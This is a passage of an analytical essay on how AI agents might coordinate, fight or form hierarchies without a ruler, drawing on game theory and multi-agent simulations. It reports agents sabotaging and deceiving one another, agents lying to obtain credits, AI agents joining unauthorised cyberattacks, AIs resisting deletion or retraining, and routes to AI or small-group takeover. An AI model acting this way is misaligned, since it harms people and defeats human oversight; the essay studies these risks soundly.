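One reply to all this, from online discussions of Matthew Barnett's posts on AI risk, is that agents with separate values, even powerful ones, would usually do better by working within a legal system than by merging or fighting everyone else. On this view, today's AIs cannot merge, and their ability to coordinate will probably improve gradually rather than come automatically with greater intelligence. People would then see power concentrating and have time to respond. Others answered that a gradual start does not rule out an eventual merger.

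The reply is a good reason to doubt that AIs will merge early, but it is weaker support for an order without a ruler, because most legal systems are enforced by a state. It fits Wentworth's minimal state better.

More broadly, Wentworth expects coordination to be easy for AIs, while tailcalled expects it to be hard for any agent. Being able to read each other's programs mainly helps agents keep bargains. It could also help them reach bargains by removing some of the secrecy that gets in the way, although an agent that lets a rival read its program reveals the worst offer it would accept.

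Schlegel and Sun suggest getting round this with a program on a sealed chip that could examine private information, give an agreed answer and provably delete the rest. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, such a program could have read Japan's plan of attack and told the Russians only that their chances were worse than they thought. But no program can show which of many bargains the agents ought to choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs of 2 each and payoffs of 2.4 and 1.2 are both stable, and each player will prefer the bargain that gives it more. Coordination could therefore become much easier for AIs, as Wentworth expects, while the limits tailcalled has in mind still apply to how they divide the gains.

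### Threats that bind

A device that makes promises reliable also makes threats reliable. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this point to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat and benefit whoever makes it.

Suppose one agent in the Hawk-Dove game moves first and locks in a program that always plays Hawk. The second agent's best reply is to yield, so the first takes the whole prize of 4. If both had waited, they could have submitted matching programs and received 2 each.

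Both agents therefore have a reason to hurry. Suppose they are equally fast, and that in 20% of cases both lock in Hawk before either sees the other's choice, and lose 3 each. Each then averages 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, half of what they would get by sharing. But an agent that waits while the other races gets 0, so racing is better than waiting unless both lock in Hawk more than 40% of the time. Software can commit within milliseconds, long before a person could step in.

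An agent could protect itself with a program that shares with agents that share and fights agents that always fight. A rival that saw this program in time would gain nothing by locking in Hawk. But if the rival locked in Hawk first, or never looked at the program, both would lose 3. Agents would therefore need to commit to this defence early.

If such commitments lasted, they would establish who yields to whom, with little fighting and without any instinct for rank. That is dominance in tailcalled's sense, and the ranking could depend on speed as much as strength. Subjects could also use commitments against a ruler. Each of the 1,000 subjects in the earlier example could submit a program that refused to pay the ruler and paid into the compensation fund if the others did the same. The ruler could respond by committing to punish the first subjects who submitted such a program.

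### Inside and outside a merger

A merged agent has no internal ranks, because it has no separate members to yield to one another. The old ranking may survive in how much weight it gives to each original agent's goals. Outsiders still face one agent with the combined force of the agents that formed it. If every powerful AI joined, the result would be the single enforcer that tailcalled predicted, but without a war.

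Whether mergers would spread that far depends partly on how decisive force is. Suppose three equally strong agents contest a pool and two of them merge. In Hirshleifer's model, if the agents put the same effort into fighting as before, the third agent's share changes from 33% to 20% when m is 2. It then has good reason to join a merger early, before its bargaining position gets worse. When m is 1, its share stays at 33%. When m is 0.5, its share rises to 41%, so it would do better to let the others merge. (This leaves out what the merged pair saves by no longer arming against each other.)

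Outsiders are safer while several strong agents remain separate. One of Glass's strategies protects generous players by treating each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. In that game, an exploiter loses about five times as much when a protector refuses to share with it as it gains by exploiting a generous player. Exploitation is therefore worthwhile only if there are more than about five generous players to exploit for each protector. Simulated populations settled into this pattern from about 20% of starting points. From the other 80%, both the protectors and the players who always shared nearly disappeared.

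Strong parties can also agree at the expense of everyone else. European powers that had often fought one another set rules for dividing Africa at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, with no African representatives present. If AI agents merged completely, nobody would be left to refuse to deal with an exploiter, and outsiders would depend entirely on the merged agent's goals.

People would probably be among the outsiders, since Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could tell a trustworthy design for a successor from a fraudulent one. An AI that served people's interests could still bargain to have them included in the merger. But if people could still shut that AI down, its partners might refuse to merge unless people gave up that power, because otherwise people could shut down the successor too.

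## What have AI agents done when no one ruled them?

AI agents cannot yet merge, and few can prove to one another what they will do, but researchers have run experiments with small groups of them that started without a ruler. One group submitted to a king, another wrote 32 new articles for its constitution and committed no crimes, and a third died out within four days.

### A sovereign among nine agents

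*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would follow Hobbes's argument and submit to a sovereign. Each of the nine agents, all running GPT-3.5 Turbo, started with 10 units of land and 2 units of food. Each day, an agent ate 1 unit of food and could take one action: farming, trading, robbing another agent or giving something away. The victim of a robbery could concede and become the robber's subordinate, or fight back, with a chance of winning that depended on the two agents' strength.

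In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under one ruler. Dai and colleagues also tried other settings and, across 85 runs, compared what agents did before and after a single ruler emerged.

| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |

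The simulation's rules explain much of this result, so it is weaker evidence for Hobbes than it looks. Submission was permanent, and if a ruler later conceded to a stronger agent, all its subordinates went with it. Each concession by an independent agent therefore permanently reduced the number of independent agents by one, so eight concessions among nine agents always left one ruler. Agents also could not warn one another about a robber or form the kind of alliance of equals that foragers use to restrain a bully. The rules also explain some of the peace that followed, because subordinates could not resist their ruler or act against it.

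Much of the early violence came from the instructions. Ten units of land produced an average of 5 units of food a day, five times what an agent needed, so most agents could have lived by farming. But the researchers told the agents that they were self-centred, that no ethical considerations restrained them and that glory mattered more than survival. They also told them that robbery could raise an agent's social position while farming would not, and that they should give in after losing many times to the same robber.

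The agents themselves mainly determined how soon they submitted, and memory affected this. In a typical standard run, agents remembered their last 30 events and reached a single ruler in 21 days. When they could remember only the previous day, they took more than 90 days on average, if they reached one at all. As in Rachum and colleagues' experiment, a little more cognitive ability helped to produce a hierarchy. The result was not inevitable, though. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its most probable answers, the agents only robbed and resisted.

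### Ten agents and laws that nobody enforced

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom. It put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days, with more than 40 places to visit, over 120 tools and access to real news. Agents died if they ran out of energy, and recharging cost credits, which they could earn, receive as gifts or steal. They could also propose laws, which passed if 70% of them agreed, and vote to remove one another.

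The town's rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but nobody enforced them. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), who later rebuilt the town for their own experiments, write in *Guardrails Between Agents* that an agent could report a crime at the police station, but nothing happened as a result.

Akkil and colleagues set up five towns with the same rules, roles and starting resources. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The researchers ran each town several times and found broadly similar outcomes, but published detailed figures for only one run of each.

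| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes as a share of actions | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| All four | 3 | about 1.4% | 15 |

The 1.4% for the mixed town represents 237 crimes. (Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* puts the number at 352, and other press counts also differ from the paper's.)

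The Claude town gives Wentworth some support, because its ten agents kept laws for 15 days without an enforcer. But they had little to disagree about. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, a level that Akkil and colleagues associate with rubber-stamping. Copies of one model often behave alike. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their version of the code. This similarity can also do harm, as when Anthropic's agents all cheated at the same time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and lowered their own scores. The mixed town is closer to an economy of agents with different owners. Support for proposals was much lower there, and seven of the ten agents died.

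The Claude agents were not entirely honest either. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious messages against the town's accounts and confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none. No other town had more than seven. But these counts overstate the difference, because a claim sent to five agents counted as five cases, and the Grok agents had only four days to make such claims.

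Survival in these towns seems to have depended more on remembering to recharge than on keeping the peace. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the Grok town's logs that its agents apparently died from lack of energy, not from violence. The GPT-5-mini agents also died out, although they committed hardly any crimes. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) reports that they lasted seven days and neglected their own survival. The Gemini town had the highest crime rate and lost nobody.

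In the mixed town, two Gemini agents called Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 crimes. One of their victims was Kade, a Claude agent whose counterpart in the Claude town, with the same name and role, had committed no crimes. After Flora set fire to Kade's home and the public library, Kade stole from Flora twice and threatened it. These were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions. They fit Hobbes's account quite well, since an agent with no aggressive habits turned to force when nobody else would deal with an aggressor.

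The influence may also work in the other direction. Grok agents broke the law in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to more law-abiding neighbours, but the agents' roles could explain part of it. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and none of them played Anchor, who was called a "conflict mediator" but was instructed to provoke conflict.

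### Punishment and prevention

Hyland-Wood and two colleagues tested what would happen if someone enforced the laws. All three helped design CoordX, the system for keeping shared records that they used in the experiments, so they have an interest in the result. To limit bias, they registered their plans in advance and published the results of all 79 runs. They did not have the original town's software, so they built a smaller version, CoordX World, with ten agents and 39 tools. Each run lasted two or three simulated days. They used one Grok model throughout because the original Grok town had been so violent.

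The main comparison was between punishing crimes afterwards and making them impossible. With punishment, an agent could report a crime, and the offender was penalized if the report was proved. In some runs, the proof came from witnesses and often failed. In others, every action left a signed record, so a true report always succeeded. With prevention, the software blocked any attempt to punch, threaten, steal or burn. The table gives totals for five runs of each arrangement.

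| Arrangement | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Punishment, with witnesses | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment, with signed records | 260 | 9 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 |

The agents committed more crimes in total when offenders faced punishment, but Anchor committed most of the crimes, and the other nine agents committed fewer. That drop could be chance, since runs with identical rules varied enormously, but it is still a reason not to conclude that AI agents ignore punishment. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite *Law in Silico*, a 2025 study in which simulated agents committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment.

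Few victims reported crimes in these runs because they had to walk to the police station to report them. The researchers ran ten more in which agents could report from anywhere, and about a third of crimes led to a report. Signed records proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses. There were also fewer crimes with signed records, 118 compared with 154. Punishments again did not stop Anchor, which committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments. The median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

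Anchor's persistence is less surprising given that threats probably gained it influence on average. Threatening another agent gained 80 points of influence, and the offender lost 210 if a report was proved. If about a third of threats were reported and every report succeeded, the expected penalty was about 69 points, less than the gain. Victims would have had to report more than 38% of threats to make the average threat lose influence. Higher penalties might not have deterred Anchor, because it was instructed to seek conflict and treated being reported as more conflict.

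Reporting could also be dangerous. In the ten later runs, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Punishers in Ng and Shen's market were also worse off for punishing, but the harm here was more serious.

Prevention avoided these problems because it did not depend on what agents wanted or on whether victims were willing to report. Across eight runs, including three from an earlier study, the software blocked 124 attempted crimes, 109 of them by Anchor. It could block only actions that a program can recognise, so agents could still lie, insult one another or agree to act against a third. In one run where the software allowed a limited number of each crime, agents made all the threats they were allowed and then started punching. One of the eight towns had no crimes but collapsed for lack of energy.

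A ruler who can prevent disobedience does not need to threaten anyone, so this kind of rule involves little dominance in tailcalled's sense. Forethought's nightwatchmen are supposed to prevent the worst violations in this way. But subjects may have less freedom under such a ruler than under one who punishes, because they cannot choose to disobey and accept the consequences. Whoever decides what the software refuses then holds most of the power.

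### When the enforcer cheats

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this danger in their last 20 runs. They divided the ten agents among three organisations, A, B and C, and gave Anchor to C. In half of the runs, C hosted the town. It decided which actions to allow, kept the only record and judged every report. In the other half, each organisation checked actions for itself. An action took effect only if the other two organisations accepted it. An accusation succeeded only if the two organisations that the accused agent didn't belong to found the crime in their own records.

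The researchers also wrote a program that made C cheat in some runs. It let C's agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and accused innocent agents from A and B.

| Who checked the agents' actions | Crimes in five runs | False accusations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| C alone, honestly | 0 | none made |
| C alone, dishonestly | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| All three, honestly | 0 | none made |
| All three, with C cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

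An honest central host therefore worked as well as shared checking. Under the dishonest host, Anchor committed all 71 crimes, more than half against other agents of C. Agents filed 42 complaints, and the host upheld none.

The researchers acknowledge that these results follow almost automatically from the rules. Shared checking defeated C because C had no say over its own agents and the other two organisations were honest. If two organisations had cheated together, they could presumably have convicted innocent agents of the third. The program that ran the town also carried out whatever the organisations decided. Outside a simulation, something must be able to stop a forbidden action, and shared checking works much better for a bank transfer that needs several approvals than for a physical attack.

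The researchers expected agents of A and B either to stop reporting crimes or to retaliate against C. Instead, their complaints rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, they rarely tried to retaliate, and nobody proposed removing any of C's agents. Human foragers have exiled or killed people who tried to dominate them, so the agents seem remarkably passive by comparison. But they had only two days to notice the pattern, and their instructions told them, falsely in this case, that the system refused crimes and proved reports.

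### Three agents with incompatible orders

In another of its experiments, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one program and asked each to rewrite it in a different programming language. Nobody told the agents to seek conflict, and at first none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model it tested, and each run lasted up to four hours.

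Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. A run could end when one agent locked the others out, when all but one gave up, or when all three accepted a truce. In some runs, the agents never resolved the conflict.

Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. With the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their harmful code and explained that they had received conflicting orders.

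This is the best evidence in these experiments for Wentworth's view that more capable agents will find it easier to coordinate. Mythos 5 was also the best of Anthropic's models at spotting a liar among four informants in a separate test, a skill that should help agents decide whom to trust. But Anthropic does not think that cooperation automatically improves with ability. Its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and more capable models could use force faster. An agent that has already won can safely be generous, and it can also ask for better terms.

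Many of the truces relied on an outside authority, because the agents asked a human to step in. That is a sensible response to contradictory orders, but it does not show that the agents could have reached a lasting settlement on their own.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the dispute themselves. They could not divide the prize, since the program could end up in only one language. They held a contest to see which version ran best rather than drawing lots, which Fearon suggests for such cases. In one run, the agent working in Rust proposed an objective test that it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself not to seem to be picking a measure that favored it. The other two agents accepted the test, lost and gave up.

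Drawing lots would have given each agent one chance in three. The contest was peaceful, but it favoured the agent that thought of it, much as the power to set an agenda can decide a vote. The two losers also abandoned their instructions. If each agent had been working for a different person, two people would have lost a dispute they may not have known about.

### Influence and free-riding

Agents can also gain influence without force or sabotage. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3. Twelve belonged to two families and six had no relatives. In each of 30 rounds, agents discussed who should produce what and then made their own decisions. They pooled their community's output and shared it according to members' preferences. Nobody could give orders or punish anyone.

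The agents soon settled into stable, specialised jobs, and some gained what the researchers call authority, meaning that others often adopted their proposals. The agents that made the most proposals had the most authority, while wealth and the amount an agent talked had no consistent effect. This finding is partly a product of the measure, because making more proposals gives an agent more chances to have one adopted. Still, it shows how a group can have leaders without dominance in tailcalled's sense, since agents faced no penalty for ignoring a proposal.

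The families mostly kept to themselves. When all the agents had similar skills, only 6.9% of proposals passed between the two families, compared with the roughly 24% expected if agents had chosen partners at random. The researchers assigned the family ties at the start, so the ties did not emerge from the simulation. But the result suggests that a village without a ruler may divide into groups that cooperate well internally and have little to do with each other.

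Agents may also choose not to have an enforcer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), as described by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, tested models in a public goods game, where each player gains by letting others fill the common pot. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, often avoided an institution that punished players who did not contribute, and then contributed little. Some non-reasoning models joined the institution and cooperated.

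This result gives tailcalled's view some support. If better reasoning makes agents more likely to free-ride on others' cooperation, they may need an enforcer they cannot avoid. It also shows why a voluntary institution is a poor substitute for a monopoly on violence, since the players who most need punishing are the most likely to stay out.

AI agents have also struggled to share resources. In 2024, according to the same summary, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in three situations where a group had to avoid exhausting a common resource, and the resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations of model and situation. Most of today's models are far more capable, and the truces between Mythos 5 agents suggest that some have become better at restraint as well as reasoning.

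### How much can simulated societies tell us?

The choice of model and the instructions affected these societies at least as much as the absence of a ruler. Under the same unenforced laws, Claude agents committed no crimes and Gemini agents committed hundreds. Instructions also affected models differently. Anchor committed most of the crimes in CoordX World, where it ran on Grok, but only three in the mixed town, where it ran on Gemini with the same instructions. So none of these experiments shows how AI agents in general behave without a ruler.

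The program running each simulated town or village also enforced limits on what agents could do, and no agent could seize control of it. Agents could not copy themselves, build weapons or buy more computing power, so none could gain a decisive advantage over the rest. Hobbes's rough equality was therefore part of the design. The experiments provide very little evidence about whether one AI could conquer the others, which tailcalled thought the most likely outcome.

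Their small scale is another weakness. The groups had 3 to 18 agents, few enough for each to know all the others, but the disagreement between Wentworth and tailcalled is about whether order can survive among very large numbers. The towns lasted 15 days at most. Human norms and institutions often take years to develop, and a habitual cheat may take more than two days to lose its reputation. Software agents can act much faster than people, but these agents took turns, and in CoordX World each had only one turn per simulated hour.

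Training on human writing makes the results still harder to interpret. Language models are trained on many stories about kings, crimes and town meetings, and very probably on Hobbes. An agent told that it lives in a town with a police station may act as a character in such a story would. GPT-3.5 may have submitted to a sovereign as a way to survive or because it was following a familiar plot, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Rachum and colleagues' agents were not trained on any text and still formed ranks, so hierarchy does not depend on human stories, but those agents had few alternatives.

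Far more capable agents may rely less on such stories. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and an agent trained mainly this way might keep a human custom only where it is useful. It could lose a habit of fairness along with a taste for revenge. Anthropic similarly says that current models know the history of norms and reputation but do not necessarily have the dispositions that this history gave people.

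Findings about one model can also go out of date quickly. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an AI agent took part in an unauthorised attack during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. When researchers replayed the situation, the model involved began the attack 83% of the time, while newer Claude models did so 0% to 13% of the time.

In another incident that year, OpenAI agents came into contact through a shared store of software packages, which nobody had approved for that use. Most of the agents active there joined in an attack on outside systems, and no one ruled them until a security team noticed them. The developers had relaxed some safeguards for the test, so the agents might have behaved differently in normal use. But these agents were not playing characters in a town, and they coordinated without anyone telling them to form a group.

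## Would human hierarchies and property survive the shift?

People owned the computers in all of these experiments and could have switched them off. Much the same is true in the wider economy today, where an AI agent cannot own a share, a field or a data centre, and whatever it earns belongs to somebody else. A shift to an economy run by agents would therefore begin with people in control of nearly all property, as well as the armies and the courts.

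### How long a head start lasts

People's share of capital could shrink even if property rights are respected. Suppose the law lets agents keep what they earn. People own 1,000 units of capital, which returns 10% a year. Agents start with no capital, earn 20 units a year in wages and invest all their income.

| Share of their income that people reinvest | Years until agents own more than people |
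|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Half | 36 |
| Nine tenths | about 176 |

People who reinvest half their income keep getting richer even as the agents overtake them, and thrifty owners could stay ahead for generations. But most people live mainly on wages and own little beyond a home, so they would lose their income early and have little to fall back on. If agents never gain the right to own anything, their earnings go to their owners, and the gap opens between people with capital and people without it.

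### Elites that survived and masters who did not

Old elites have often outlived changes that looked certain to ruin them. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models how this happens by separating legal power, such as the vote, from practical power, which comes from money, organisation or armed men. Giving everyone the vote reduces the elite's legal power, so the elite has a reason to invest in practical power. Sometimes this investment makes up for the whole loss. The country then stays a democracy but keeps economic rules that favour the elite, an outcome Acemoglu and Robinson call "captured democracy".

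An elite's small size helps it resist redistribution. Suppose a reform would move 1,000 units a year from 100 rich families to a million other citizens. Each family stands to lose 10 units and might well spend half of that on resisting. Each citizen stands to gain a thousandth of a unit, which is hardly worth attending a meeting for.

The American South after the Civil War fits this pattern. Planters lost their slaves, but many kept their land. Within a few decades, Southern states had taken the vote from most Black men, and many freed people were sharecropping on planters' land. An elite that could buy AI agents to lobby, campaign and monitor its opponents might spend even less to gain practical power.

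Bought power lasts only while those who supply it stay loyal. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, built up a regiment of Mamluks, soldiers whom traders had enslaved as boys, mostly on the steppes north of the Black Sea. Rulers valued such soldiers because they had no relatives or land in the country and depended entirely on their master. When al-Salih died in 1249, his son Turanshah began to favour his own followers over the regiment. Its officers killed him the next year, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. Peasants still paid taxes under the Mamluks, and the hierarchy survived with new people at the top.

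The people who supply force can also lose their place because something cheaper replaces them. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives the example of Japan's samurai, whose skill with the sword mattered little once conscripted peasants had rifles and artillery. Planters survived a great upheaval because they still owned something scarce, whereas samurai offered a service that had become cheap. Soldiers, police officers and most other workers would be in the samurai's position if machines could do their jobs.

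### When states no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. States pay attention to their citizens partly because they need them, and that need could fade gradually.

Taxes are one source of citizens' leverage over their government. Suppose that citizens' work provides 80% of a government's revenue, and that a harsh policy would drive a quarter of them out of work. The policy would cost the government 20% of its income. If AI did most of the work and citizens provided only 5% of revenue, the same policy would cost it 1.25%. Governments that live on oil money, which political scientists call rentier states, already face less of this pressure. Olson's ruler protected his subjects because he depended on their taxes, and he would stop if he no longer did.

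Governments also depend on the population for soldiers and police. If a government harms the population too much, those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Ordinary people can also revolt as a last resort, and the chance of unrest makes governments more responsive long before any revolt begins. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI will weaken both checks. Machines could do much of the work of soldiers and police, and better surveillance could let a state predict a protest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government.

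In Carvalho's account of the industrial revolution, the advanced economies created unemployment insurance, pensions and public education to stave off socialist revolution. He fears that an elite that no longer depended on the masses would want to undo such reforms, and would have no reason to support a universal basic income for people who had lost their jobs. He presents this as a possible catastrophe, not a forecast.

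Dependence does not explain everything, though. Norway found oil in 1969 and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it already had strong, well-used institutions. Citizens who still have the vote when AI takes over most work could use it to secure a share of the proceeds. But captured democracy is a reason to doubt that the vote alone would be enough. Even people who lived comfortably on dividends would still depend on courts and governments that no longer needed them.

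### When a few people no longer need the rest

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that a small group could use AI to seize power, because it would no longer need thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. A smaller plot is also easier to keep secret. If each member has a 1% chance of giving it away, a plot of 500 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while a plot of ten has about a 90% chance.

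*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several ways a person or small group could take or keep power once armies are largely automated. A dictator could build a force of drones and robots that always obeyed him and use it to put down any uprising. An elected leader could turn such a force against the rest of the government. Employees of the company that made the machines could hide instructions in their software, and a group outside the state might build its own army.

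Foreign enemies could also take over an automated army by hacking it. Capturing an army is more tempting than destroying it, because the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Suppose two sides have 100 robots each. If one side destroys half of the other's robots, it leads by 100 to 50, and its share of the prize in Hirshleifer's model with a decisiveness of 2 would be 80%. If it captures them instead, it leads by 150 to 50, and its share would be 90%.

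*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how human influence could weaken in general, so that even a president or chief executive may end up with little more real control than anyone else. Davidson and his co-authors, by contrast, expect AI to strengthen whoever is already near the top. Both could happen, one after the other. A ruler who uses AI to replace every general and official who might refuse an order would have no one to help him if the AI disobeyed. He would then depend on his AI systems as Turanshah depended on the Mamluks.

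Carvalho thinks the leading AI companies could become rivals to governments. If much of the world's economy relied on a few of them, they could punish a country by cutting off its access, which he compares to a national strike. This power depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up, since a country with another supplier would have less to fear.

Governments had only limited authority over these companies in late 2026. In the United States, six of them made voluntary commitments to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, but none was law. The European Union had gone further, and The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the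 European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. All of these measures depend on companies obeying the courts, and fines would do little to deter a company whose machines could defeat the police.

### Peace through trade

Suppose instead that AIs have goals of their own and enough power to be dangerous, but not enough to be sure of winning a war against humanity. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law currently pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. A company may delete or retrain an AI at any time, and has good reason to do so if the AI's goals differ from its own. The AI has an equally good reason to resist, and threats of punishment do little to deter it because it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

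In the model, people and AIs are two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. An attack by AIs means permanently removing people from power. The model's numbers are only illustrative.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

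This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000.

A right not to be deleted could solve this only if people gain enough from making AIs work. Suppose a one-sided attack, in which people make AIs work, brings in 5,000, and the right guarantees AIs 1,500 of it, leaving people with 3,500. The AIs would obey, since fighting would bring them only 1,000, and people would prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they get by leaving AIs alone. But if the attack brings in only 3,999, people cannot give AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. People also give something up each time they respect such a right, so AIs would have reason to doubt that it would last.

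Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as companies can. Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. An attack would end all future trade, which gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, both will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 deals, more than either could have got by attacking.

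They leave out the possibility that people and AIs value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just raise the number of deals required. That is true only if deals are frequent enough. If gains a year away count for 10% less, the two sides need about 167 deals a year for peace to be worth 5,000. With 100 deals a year, even endless trade is worth only about 3,000, so attacking is the better choice.

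Both sides also have to trust each other, because a side that keeps trading while the other attacks gets nothing. Each side has to think the other about 99.9% likely to keep the peace if future trade is worth 5,001, more than 50% likely if it is worth 6,000, and about 17% likely if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual attack remains a stable outcome, but think granting AIs rights early would help by showing them that people meant to cooperate.

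Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In neither case could one side do without the other entirely.

### What people could still sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once human labour is worth nothing to AIs. They think this could take a very long time, even if AIs become better at every job. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 of income by doing it herself, so she pays a slower accountant $300. In the same way, an AI might pay people to maintain its servers because its own computing time was too valuable to use on the job.

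This works only if people do not use up whatever the AI is short of. Suppose looking after a server would take computing time worth $50 to the AI, and a person will do it for $20. The AI hires the person. But if the land and energy that keep the person alive could run chips earning another $60, the AI would do better to take them. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that an AI short of energy would have strong reason to seize the world's power stations and let people "starve in the dark", while one short of chips might trade with people indefinitely. But an AI can build more chips and robots, so the shortage that makes people worth hiring might not last.

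They would not give AIs every human right. An AI free to copy or improve itself could quickly change the balance of power, and a right to privacy would let it hide how strong it had become. On Fearon's account, both would make war more likely. So their proposal depends on a state, run by people, that can inspect AIs, limit their growth and enforce their contracts. Such a state would do somewhat more than Wentworth's minimal state.

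### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, argues that people's property could be safe even if nobody wanted to hire them. He uses the example of Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth. The other 49 American states could change the constitution to let them confiscate it, and they would win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would fear being next.

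The prize is also smaller than it sounds, at only about $3,000 for each of the other Americans. Someone who owns $200,000 would be worse off if the precedent raised their own risk of losing everything by more than 1.5 percentage points. AI agents could reason in the same way. If people owned a twentieth as much as the agents, robbing them would make the agents about 5% richer, so an added risk of about 5 percentage points of losing everything would be enough to deter them. If people owned as much as the agents, the added risk would have to be 50 points. Human property is therefore most tempting early in the shift, when people are also best able to defend it.

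Assadi's main historical example is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy of seizing factories and grain and suppressing private trade between 1918 and 1921. In *48*, a February 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their population. Russia was also fighting a civil war, which accounts for part of these losses. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it, whereas taking property from owners who produce nothing would not directly reduce output. Assadi's argument therefore depends on whether such seizures would frighten those who do the work.

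The interviewer, Daniel Filan, made the same objection, that AIs could agree to dispossess only those who do nothing useful. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs will expect newer models to replace them. They will then be in the same position as people, with savings but no work to offer, so a rule against useless owners would threaten them too. Even the most capable AIs, which might feel safe, would have to consider how the others would react. Filan imagined that such AIs did 60% of the work and weaker ones 40%. If the weaker ones feared for their property, they might stop working, demand higher pay or threaten to destroy their own hardware.

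Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs would have an incentive human conquerors lack, because they could run copies of themselves on the computers they seized. Assadi answered that small, cheap models would probably always suit some simple jobs, so the strong AIs would have to replace any they destroyed. The fear of becoming obsolete may be the weaker part of his case, because an AI that could merge with a better model, or leave its savings to a successor with the same goals, would lose nothing it cared about when it was replaced.

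### Law among AIs only

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI that robbed people would frighten other AIs. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that nobody thinks a man is a thief because he takes eggs from a hen in his own barn. AIs could likewise respect one another's property but not people's, especially if they could inspect one another's minds. They also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey the mice. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot say when or how this arrangement would end, but they are confident that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power.

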